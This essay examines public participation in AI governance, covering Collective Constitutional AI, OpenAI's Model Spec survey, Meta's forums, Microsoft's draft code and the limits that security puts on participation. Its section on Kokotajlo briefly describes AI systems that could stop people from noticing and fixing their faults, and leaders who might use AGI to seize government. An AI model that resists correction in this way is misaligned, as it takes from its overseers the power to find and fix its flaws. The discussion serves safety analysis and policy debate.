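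Companies can also capture participation more quietly, by supporting the kinds that suit them. *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that work on random selection and deliberation has inspired AI companies to fund research on democracy, and calls for a broader agenda. A panel that dissolves after a few weekends is a more comfortable partner for a company than a union or a patients' association, which will still be there a year later to check whether the company did what it promised.

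## Running a public process and acting on its result

After the company behind the medicine chatbot has decided who should take part and which decision they can influence, it still has to use their opinions to change the product or explain why it didn't. This takes seven steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the rest pointless.

| Step | Main options | What they cost |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The organiser fixes it, or participants can amend it | A fixed question is quick but may exclude the answer people want to give; an open one produces suggestions that nobody can act on |
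| Recruitment | Open call, paid survey panel, or lottery | An open call is cheap but attracts people who already care; a panel misses people who never take online surveys; a lottery is slow |
| Briefing | None, a short text, or hearings with opposing experts | Without a briefing people may misunderstand the choice; with one, whoever writes it can steer them |
| Deliberation or voting | Votes on short statements, or discussion in small groups | Voting records first reactions; discussion takes far more time, and confident speakers may dominate |
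| Aggregation | Majority vote, support across opposing groups, or a report that participants write | Votes lose people's reasons; a written report can hide how many people disagreed |
| Decision | Advice, advice the company must answer, or a binding result | The more power participants have, the more it matters that the earlier steps were fair |
| Reply | A general summary, or a reason for each recommendation | Detailed replies take staff time and expose weak reasons |

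Public processes vary in how much time participants give. If 1,000 people each spend half an hour voting, they contribute 500 hours. If 100 people meet for 12 hours on each of four weekends, they contribute 4,800. At $15.50 an hour, paying participants costs $7,750 for the first process and $74,400 for the second, excluding rooms, travel, experts and moderators. The second process is more expensive, but its participants have time to hear from experts, such as a pharmacist, and change their minds.

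People may still disagree after discussion, so an organiser should decide in advance how to report a split. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a study in which Montréal residents rated pictures of streets. Structured discussion brought them closer together on some criteria, but disagreement remained.

The company should also say what it will do with the result before seeing it. It could promise to adopt any rule that 70% of the panel supports unless its pharmacists find the rule unsafe, and in that case to publish the pharmacists' reasons within 30 days. A promise made afterwards is worth much less, because the company can choose a threshold that produces the answer it wanted.

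### How votes became rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, used public votes to write the rules for training a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first of its kind.

They built on a training method called constitutional AI. A model receives a written principle and two answers to a question, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Developers then train the chatbot on many such choices. Anthropic had previously written the list of principles, or constitution, itself.

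A survey firm recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The team screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable, but it left out the views of people who knew least about a technology that might still affect them.

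Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The team then turned the votes into principles:

1. **Examples.** The researchers supplied 21 statements to show what a rule might look like.
2. **Voting.** Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.
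3. **Moderation.** The team removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements.
4. **Grouping.** Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other.
5. **Scoring.** Each statement received a score for its support across both groups.
6. **Selection.** The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
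7. **Rewriting.** Researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The score in step 5 is called group-aware consensus. For a statement *s* and two groups A and B, it is

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | A, *s*) × P(agree | B, *s*),

where each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. The selection rule in step 6 put the cut-off at about 0.723. Some invented votes show how this differs from counting heads:

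| Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 | Included |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | Left out |
| 95% | 50% | 79% | 0.48 | Left out |

A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because a bare majority could not pass a statement and the smaller group could block one. But the method protects a minority only if it is large enough, and its members vote similarly enough, for the software to detect it. If 3% of participants use a wheelchair and everyone else rejects their proposal, its score will be close to zero.

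The cut-off also had little to do with what the public wanted. The team matched the length of Anthropic's constitution because it feared that a very different text might not work with its unmodified training method. That is a sensible reason for an experiment, but a company making real decisions this way would need a better one.

The researchers also had a lot of influence through moderation. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a constitution cannot give a chatbot a way to report anything. A participant who wanted the company itself to behave differently would have faced the same limit.

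### What the public's model did differently

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. This comparison is unusually good evidence about public input because the second model shows what the developer would have produced without it.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. More of its guidance was about what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

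| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as an Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harm-related Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |

An Elo score summarises how often people prefer one model to another. Under the usual formula, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so the gap on harm is small. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table. Anthropic's constitution made the model slightly safer if the text is right, but slightly less safe if the table is right.

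The bias result is more encouraging, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. But the model trained on the public's rules matched Americans' political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give political opinions more often. That would make sense, since people can want an impartial chatbot even if they aren't impartial themselves.

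When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model gave scientists' reasons for thinking it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Such examples suggest that the constitution had an effect, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this question was still open. The experiment also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, such as the one between being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm, even though people disagree most about those conflicts.

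The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues that the participants needed a better briefing. It cites contributions such as "AI should be more convenient", which is too vague to train on. But it also objects to "say when it doesn't know", which is a good rule for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

The exercise had a small but traceable effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a constitution that mainly explains its reasoning, which makes any single contribution harder to trace.

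### OpenAI's grants and its survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI began with its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which in 2023 gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of asking the public how AI should behave. Their methods ranged from deliberative polling to asking communities to probe a model for faults. The Odyssean Institute notes that the teams' role was purely advisory and that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's release decisions.

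In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to continue the work. By February 2025 it was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported the results of a fuller exercise on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They could write in their own language but had to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained the ranking.

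Ranking answers was easier for participants than commenting on a long rulebook, but it made OpenAI's job harder because the company had to infer rules from the rankings. OpenAI built a model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

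The 80% figure is only an indirect measure of public approval. OpenAI chose the prompts, and a different selection could have given a different figure. The ranking model also had to interpret vague rules, and earlier training on human preferences probably affected its interpretations. Its rankings may therefore have matched people's partly because it had learned what people like, rather than because the Model Spec required those answers.

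OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that participants would want the chatbot to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read a million people's answers this way.

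OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were not feasible. Reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as whether a permissive rule could help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. Such risks are a legitimate reason to reject a popular proposal. However, OpenAI did not show participants the final wording, so they had no chance to say whether it reflected what they meant.

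OpenAI also said that the higher a rule stood in its hierarchy, the less likely it was to adopt a change to that rule. The public therefore had the most influence over the defaults and the least over the rules that override everything else.

OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of its Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Changing the document is a real effect, but users would notice only if the models' behaviour changed too.

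### Meta's community forums

Meta chose discussion over voting and worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read a briefing, talk in small groups and question experts. They then answer the same survey again so the organisers can see how opinions change.

The first forum, in 2022, dealt with bullying in virtual reality. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Stanford published the results in April 2024. Majorities in each country thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. A later forum extended the programme to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

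Participants in these forums had more chance to learn than the people who voted on Polis, and the second survey gives a better idea of considered opinion. But Stanford's results describe what participants thought, not what Meta did about it. Conditional approval is also easy to misuse. A company can quote the majority that accepts a chatbot with a memory if users are told about it, then put the notice where few will read it.

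### Microsoft's comment period

In September 2026, Microsoft published a complete draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a set of rules for its own models, and gave anyone six weeks to comment. It had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026).

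The timing was good because Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train its models, and it plans to use a revised version from 2027. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the company also intends to publish what it learned from the comments.

Some of the questions were better than others. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* quotes Microsoft as asking where the language was "too loose to evaluate". This is a good question because a commenter can point to a sentence and suggest a better one. But Microsoft also asked how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping safety constraints. Someone who thought progress should slow down would have had to dispute the premise before answering.

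An open comment period is cheap to run, and it lets experts and campaigners raise points that the company hadn't considered. But people decide for themselves whether to comment, so if 900 of 1,000 commenters oppose a rule, the company should look at their reasons but can't conclude that 90% of the public opposes it.

The comment period ended in late October and Microsoft promised the revision by the end of the year, so it is too early to judge the effect. When the new text appears, readers can compare it with the September draft and check whether it still states without qualification that Microsoft's models "are not conscious". That statement resembles the confident denials that Butlin and Lappas warn against, and philosophers are likely to have objected to it.

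| Process | Who took part | What they did | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Wrote rules and voted on them | A research model, and one principle in Claude's constitution in 2024 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they recruited | Tested methods | A new team at OpenAI |
| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Discussed policies and answered two surveys | None identified in Stanford's results |
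| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Microsoft's comment period, 2026 | Anyone who wanted to comment | Responded to a draft | Revision due by the end of 2026 |

### How often input changes a decision

Companies chose which programmes to publicise, so these may give too favourable an impression. For *Going Public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues at the Ada Lovelace Institute conducted 12 interviews with industry practitioners and other experts about participation inside the companies. Interviewees generally thought participation helped to make AI benefit society, but they described it as expensive and scattered across uncoordinated teams, and they worried about exploiting participants. Companies also had little incentive to be open about this work. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants had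 no decision-making power and that their input had little lasting effect on the companies.

Twelve interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the study predates most of the programmes described here, but it helps explain a pattern in them. If one research team runs a consultation and a different team decides what to release, the first team can run it well and still have no effect on what is released.

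At first glance, participation looks better outside commercial laboratories. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 participatory AI projects, mostly in public, civic and humanitarian settings, and records the stages at which people took part. A project could count at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
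| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

Eighty-five projects involved people in defining the problem, which is encouraging because the most is left to decide at that stage. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, so the catalogue can't show how often participation has influence. Having a way to influence decisions also doesn't prove that anyone's input changed the outcome. More than half of the projects came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya, partly because the searches relied mainly on sources in English and German.

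*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, which found that most projects consulted people but did not share authority with them.

Even a successful change can leave most participants indifferent. In Mushkani's research in Montréal, the team adjusted an image generator to residents' preferences for public spaces. Residents then compared the adjusted and original versions 2,100 times. They preferred the adjusted one in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and had no preference in 1,100. An organiser could truthfully report that the adjusted version won 70% of the comparisons in which people had a preference, or that it won a third of all comparisons, but an honest reply to participants would include both figures.

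### The Allegheny County screening tool

A decision can be effectively made before public consultation begins. Pandey and Saxena argue that this happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool uses records to score the family's risk. Staff consider the score when deciding whether to investigate.

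In 2014, the county asked for bids to build decision support tools. It later said that community engagement had been a priority throughout and that it had held six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena checked who had attended. The outside stakeholders named in an official evaluation included caseworkers, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents they studied listed as participants the families whom the tool would score.

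The meetings also covered a narrow set of questions. One was whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already held. In separate research, families raised a more basic objection, that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no sign that officials had treated this objection as a possible reason to change the design.

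The outside ethics reviewers didn't reopen the question of whether the county should predict the risk, either. They wrote that it was hard to think of an ethical argument against using "the most accurate predictive instrument", which assumes that the county should use one.

Pandey and Saxena rely on documents, so they could have missed a family's objection that came up in a meeting but wasn't written down. They are also openly critical of this kind of participation, while the county regarded its process as a model of responsible practice. Some of the professionals the county consulted probably understood families' circumstances. Still, a claim to have engaged the community is hard to defend when the people most affected don't appear in the record.

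Frontline staff later proved important. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that workers reduced the gap to 9% by using their own judgement. The county was right to involve caseworkers, but they could not also speak for the families.

A legal requirement can make consultation harder to ignore. In Oakland, California, the city can't buy new surveillance technology until the city council approves it, and the council must first consider the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission. Even so, the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested. Participants also need information and someone with the time to pursue it.

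### The participation ledger

Allegheny could count its meetings, but outsiders couldn't trace what anyone's contribution had changed. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes to fix this with a "participation ledger", a database that links each contribution to the change it prompted, and each change to a test that anyone with access can repeat.

Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects that take participation seriously. Three clearly explained how they had recruited people, but only one clearly explained how it paid them, and none fully documented which contributions had led to which changes.

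The medicine chatbot can show how an entry would work. Everything in it is invented:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contribution | A mother reports that the chatbot gave her an adult dose because she mentioned her son's age late in the conversation. She receives $60 and allows the company to use her report for testing but not for training. |
| Change | The chatbot now asks who the medicine is for before it gives any dose. |
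| Test | 40 conversations in which the user mentions a child late; two pharmacists mark the answers. |
| Result before the change | 9 of 40 pass |
| Result after the change | 40 of 40 pass |
| Result after the next update | 34 of 40 pass |
| Voucher | A patients' association uses its agreed right to pause all advice on doses until the test passes again. |
| Result after the repair | 40 of 40 pass, and advice on doses resumes |
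| Credit | The mother receives a second payment because her test caught the fault. |

The repeated test is the most valuable part, because companies update their models often and an update can undo an improvement without anyone noticing. Repeating the test turns one person's complaint into a permanent check. Like any small test, it can still miss failures, since 40 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

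The voucher gives participants some real power only if the company has agreed to it in a contract or built it into its release process. The ledger can record that the patients' association asked for a pause, but it can't impose the pause by itself.

The company also needs to record what it refuses to do. Suppose another parent asks it to stop giving doses for children altogether. A useful refusal might read:

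> The head of product refused this on 3 March. Many parents who use the chatbot have no pharmacist nearby, and we think they would be worse off without it. Two of our five pharmacists disagreed. We will reconsider if we confirm one overdose in a child.

An outsider can now challenge the reason, ask the two pharmacists for their view and hold the company to its promise. A ledger that left out refusals would list only successes. Mushkani sees a similar risk that staff might leave out inconvenient contributions, and suggests that community representatives co-sign changes. The proposed ledger also stores a hash of each entry so that auditors can detect later edits, but they can't use the hashes to find a contribution that nobody entered.

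Pandey and Saxena argue that institutions record the kinds of input that fit their forms and filter out the kinds that would restrain them most, such as a demand not to use a system at all. A more elaborate form could make this worse. Adding a box for refusals would partly help, because people could then record "do not build this", but the organisation would still control the reply.

The ledger has other drawbacks. It could expose people who criticise their employer or government, so Mushkani allows pseudonyms and restricted access. Payments may tempt people to submit worthless tests, and small charities may struggle with the paperwork. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the database format but reports no use of the ledger in a working public service, so its benefits are plausible but unproven.

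### Decoration or a useful start

Critics say most of these exercises are for show. The Odyssean Institute compares OpenAI's grants to market research presented as a public good, because the company learned what people wanted without giving up any control. Pandey and Saxena add that an organisation can truthfully say it consulted people and then use the consultation as evidence of consent.

On this view, a consultation held only for show can be worse than none, because it uses up the time of people who have little to spare. Tawana Petty, who campaigned for years against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted" after the city council voted to keep the technology. People who have had that experience may not turn up to the next consultation, even if it is genuine.

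The defence of these exercises is that limited input is better than none. The public's constitution reduced bias without making the model noticeably less capable, and a principle from the exercise reached a commercial product. OpenAI changed some of its rules. Both organisations published their data, so other researchers can check the analysis and design better processes. If a company waited for a perfect process, its own staff would continue to make all the decisions.

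Whether the defence works depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the company would have written the rules alone, a thousand people's votes are an improvement, even if the company can ignore them. If legislators were about to give the public a binding say, and the company's consultation persuaded them not to, the public is worse off. There is little direct evidence about how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason for companies to describe these exercises as research or advice, not as democratic control.

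The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, opposes this approach because he thinks participation in AI uses a lot of resources and that making existing government bodies more democratic would be better. His argument is persuasive for questions that a regulator already handles, but less helpful for a chatbot's tone or default answers, which regulators rarely decide and probably shouldn't.

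The best way to tell whether a public process influenced a decision or was only for show is to publish the intended decision before the process begins. Huang and colleagues effectively did this by training a second model on Anthropic's own rules, and Microsoft did it by publishing a draft. If the final decision matches the first version, the public may have agreed with it, but the organiser should then be able to show that agreement in the results.

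Outsiders can look for particular signs at each step:

| Failure | Signs |
|---|---|
| The decision was already closed | The organiser has signed contracts or announced a launch date; no available answer would stop or delay the project |
| The wrong people took part | Professionals speak for the people affected; the organiser reports how many attended but not who they were |
| The briefing steered people | One side wrote it; participants could not call their own witnesses |
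| Aggregation removed dissent | Staff chose the threshold after seeing the votes; nobody published the excluded statements; the summary has no minority view |
| Nobody had to act | The team that ran the process has no contact with the team that decides; no named person must reply |
| The reply was empty | It thanks participants and lists "themes" but gives no reason for any refusal |
| The change did not last | No test checks it after updates; the organiser can't say which version of the product still contains it |

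## Deciding whether security justifies restricting participation

When a developer or a government keeps a project secret for security reasons, it usually shuts the public out of decisions about that project too. This is sometimes justified, but less often than it seems, because people can usually take part without knowing the facts that would help an attacker.

Suppose a patients' panel must decide whether to switch off the medicine chatbot while developers fix the flaw that makes it recommend a fatal dose in response to one particular question. The panel needs to know how likely an ordinary user is to ask that question by accident and how long the repair will take. It doesn't need the question's wording, which is what an attacker wants.

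### Secrets that the public has agreed to

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that secrecy is legitimate only if the public can debate and approve the policy of keeping secrets of that kind. For example, a town can vote to let its police use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are. Immanuel Kant similarly held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. His test applies to the principle, not the action itself, so it leaves room for some secrets (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

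Officials can't ask the public whether to keep a particular secret without revealing it, so they can never be sure that people would have agreed. People can still set a rule for secrecy in advance and judge later how officials used it, though this is a weaker form of approval than approving each secret.

In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) adds that people should at least know that a secret exists. He treats the difference between shallow and deep secrets as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. The sorts of people can matter more than the number. If the CIA is planning an assassination, telling a few Justice Department lawyers may change the outcome more than telling another dozen CIA officers, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law.

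Thompson's and Pozen's arguments suggest five questions to ask about any restriction:

| Question | A good answer for the chatbot | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is sensitive? | The wording of one question | "Our safety work" |
| From whom must the company keep it? | People who might use it to obtain a fatal dose; pharmacists and rival companies may see it | Everyone outside the company |
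| For how long? | Until the repair, and for 60 days at most | "As long as necessary" |
| Who agreed? | The patients' panel approved the rule in January, and an outside pharmacist confirmed that it covers this case | The head of product |
| Would a narrower limit do? | No, because the company already publishes everything except the wording | Nobody has checked |

A company that wants to restrict participation for security reasons should first say what is sensitive. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a narrower restriction would work. In an emergency, the company may have to act before anyone has agreed to a rule. It should then set an early expiry date for the restriction and ask for approval before extending it.

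### When the project's existence is the secret

These questions are much harder to apply when revealing that a project exists would do harm. The public can't debate a project it doesn't know exists, and nobody outside the project can ask whether a narrower limit would be enough. Pozen finds no good democratic defence of such deep secrets. People can sensibly agree to let officials hide certain details, but he doubts that they can meaningfully consent to actions they will have no idea about.

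The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld used the argument from necessity to defend the deep secrecy around the Manhattan Project, on the grounds that a democracy's first task is to survive. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska objects that a rule permitting secrecy above some level of danger tends to weaken, because officials can argue that each new threat calls for a lower threshold. British governments, for example, were supposed to veto the release of Cabinet minutes only in exceptional cases, but the Information Commissioner complained that they were vetoing most orders to release them.

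Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can't authorise secrecy in advance. At most, people may later find no reason to regret the secrecy, which excuses the officials without making their action a precedent. This is a useful warning against treating a good outcome as permission to keep secrets again, but it gives little guidance to an official who has to decide now whether to keep something secret.

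A partial solution is to seek public agreement to a general category of projects rather than to each one. A legislature could publicly allow the army to develop unnamed weapons, provided that certain legislators know about each project and that its existence becomes public after a fixed number of years. People would then know that such projects might exist, though not what they were. However, the broader the category, the less meaningful the public's agreement is. "Secret weapons" is already very broad, and agreement to "anything important to national security" would be nearly meaningless.

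Few frontier AI projects need to keep their existence secret. Rivals already assume that the leading developers are training their next models, so confirming it helps them little. A project might need this secrecy if news of a discovery would be enough to show others where to look.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project supports both sides of this argument. Its leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and German scientists who learned of a huge American effort would have concluded that the problem was worth solving. Secrecy also allowed the United States to bomb Japan without warning. Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have learned enough to respond. But the German programme never came close to a bomb, so it's unclear how much secrecy slowed it.

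Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, draws a less flattering lesson in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he published in 2025. He points out that the project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. That is broadly right, although a few members of Congress did know:

| Who | What they knew | When |
|---|---|---|
| Most members of Congress | Nothing about a bomb, though they had approved budgets that paid for it | Until August 1945 |
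| A few congressional leaders | That the army was building an atomic bomb and needed money for it | From 1944 |
| Harry Truman | As a senator, that a large plant in Washington State was secret war work; as president, the full story | June 1943; April 1945 |
| Soviet intelligence | That Britain and the United States were working on a bomb; later, the details of the plutonium design | By 1942; by mid-1945 |

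In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

Some of the secrecy also protected officials from embarrassment. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that if the Manhattan Project failed, it would face relentless investigation and criticism. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, so Congress had a fair claim to ask about it. By then Allied investigators had also established that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for hurry and much of the reason for secrecy.

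In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote a report that recommended demonstrating the atomic bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would encourage an arms race, and they doubted that Americans would support such an attack if they knew what the weapon could do. Franck took the report to Washington, but there is no clear evidence that Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, ever read it. A few days later, four scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

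Leo Szilard, another of the seven, then organised a petition to Truman. He and 69 colleagues asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They sent it through official channels, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany. He probably never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and the army kept the petition secret for more than a decade.

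Security explains why the Chicago scientists couldn't publish their views during the war, but not why the president didn't hear them. They had helped to build the bomb and could have met him without revealing anything to an enemy. They might have been wrong about the demonstration, and Oppenheimer's group did at least consider one. Still, many more people with clearance could have had a say in the decision to drop the bomb on a city, because that was a moral and political question and not a narrow technical secret like the bomb's design.

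### The case for restricting access to AI

Developers of frontier AI have to worry about theft, misuse and rivalry between states, and each worry supports a different restriction. A model's weights are files, and a thief who copies them has the whole model and can strip out its safeguards, so developers have reason to guard the weights closely. A paying customer can also misuse a model by asking it for help with an attack, so developers may need to vet their users too.

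Rivalry raises the stakes of both. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of attacks on civilian and military infrastructure, and argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A government that believes this may want to hide how far ahead its companies are. Of the three worries, only rivalry does much to justify keeping a model's capabilities secret, and the secrecy works only if the rival doesn't already know about them.

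### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds it to keep it secret for months while using it to automate the company's research. A few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

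He thinks this would probably end badly. Some faults would lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and a single fault of that kind could be catastrophic in a system with wide access and responsibility. A small team in a hurry is likely to miss one. If the team got everything right, its leaders would control a technology that could help them take over the government, and even well-meaning people might be tempted to use it to avoid blame for risks they had taken earlier.

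Kokotajlo used to think openness would make matters worse by speeding up the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects the Chinese government to find out through spying even if the American public doesn't.

His compromise is to keep the weights closed but to open up capabilities and safety arguments. He suggests that companies should:

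- publish their best internal results on every important measure of capability once a model reaches agreed scores
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models used inside the company
- publish an up-to-date safety case, meaning an argument for why the company isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission

He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety problem. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, so on Arnstein's ladder the public would reach only consultation.

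A commenter on the essay doubts that publicity would spread power, arguing that whoever chooses the system's goals would keep the power and that nobody has a method for faithfully combining the wishes of all humanity. These are fair reasons to think disclosure is not enough, but they are a weak argument for secrecy, because people can't demand a better process for a system they have never heard of.

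The strongest reply to Kokotajlo is that closed weights don't stop misuse. Suppose that each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. With 10,000 researchers, the chance of at least one such case in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 500 researchers, it is about 5%. These figures are invented. Monitoring would also limit the damage, since a company can close an account but can't recall stolen weights. But if a model can find serious flaws in the software that hospitals use, a few days of unnoticed misuse might be enough to cause serious harm. Kokotajlo's argument therefore supports publishing capabilities and safety cases much more strongly than it supports giving 10,000 people access at once. A company could start with a few hundred vetted researchers and add more as its monitoring proved effective.

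### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The lawyer Katherine Forrest writes in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (2026) that a news article leaked the model's existence in late March. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not release it to the public.

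The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and promised a public report within 90 days.

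The public knew that Anthropic was keeping some information secret, and also knew that the model existed, roughly what it could do and who the main partners were. For many of the flaws developers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published a hash of the details, which would let it prove later what it had found.

Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, gave his view in his title, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. OpenAI wanted to equip defenders faster. According to CEPA, a think tank, OpenAI argued that criminals would adopt whatever tools they could get, so the best protection was to give good tools to vetted defenders first. The White House, by contrast, opposed Anthropic's plans to expand access.

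In April, Anthropic planned to expand Project Glasswing to British financial institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access.

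The criterion is sensible, but it favours large organisations. A small country's only hospital network could collapse and affect far fewer than 100 million people. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* accepts that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objects that a private company was deciding alone whose infrastructure got protection first. It also argues that 50 companies can't replace the specialists who understand medical devices or industrial control systems. An attacker with that expertise might get more out of the model than Anthropic's engineers could.

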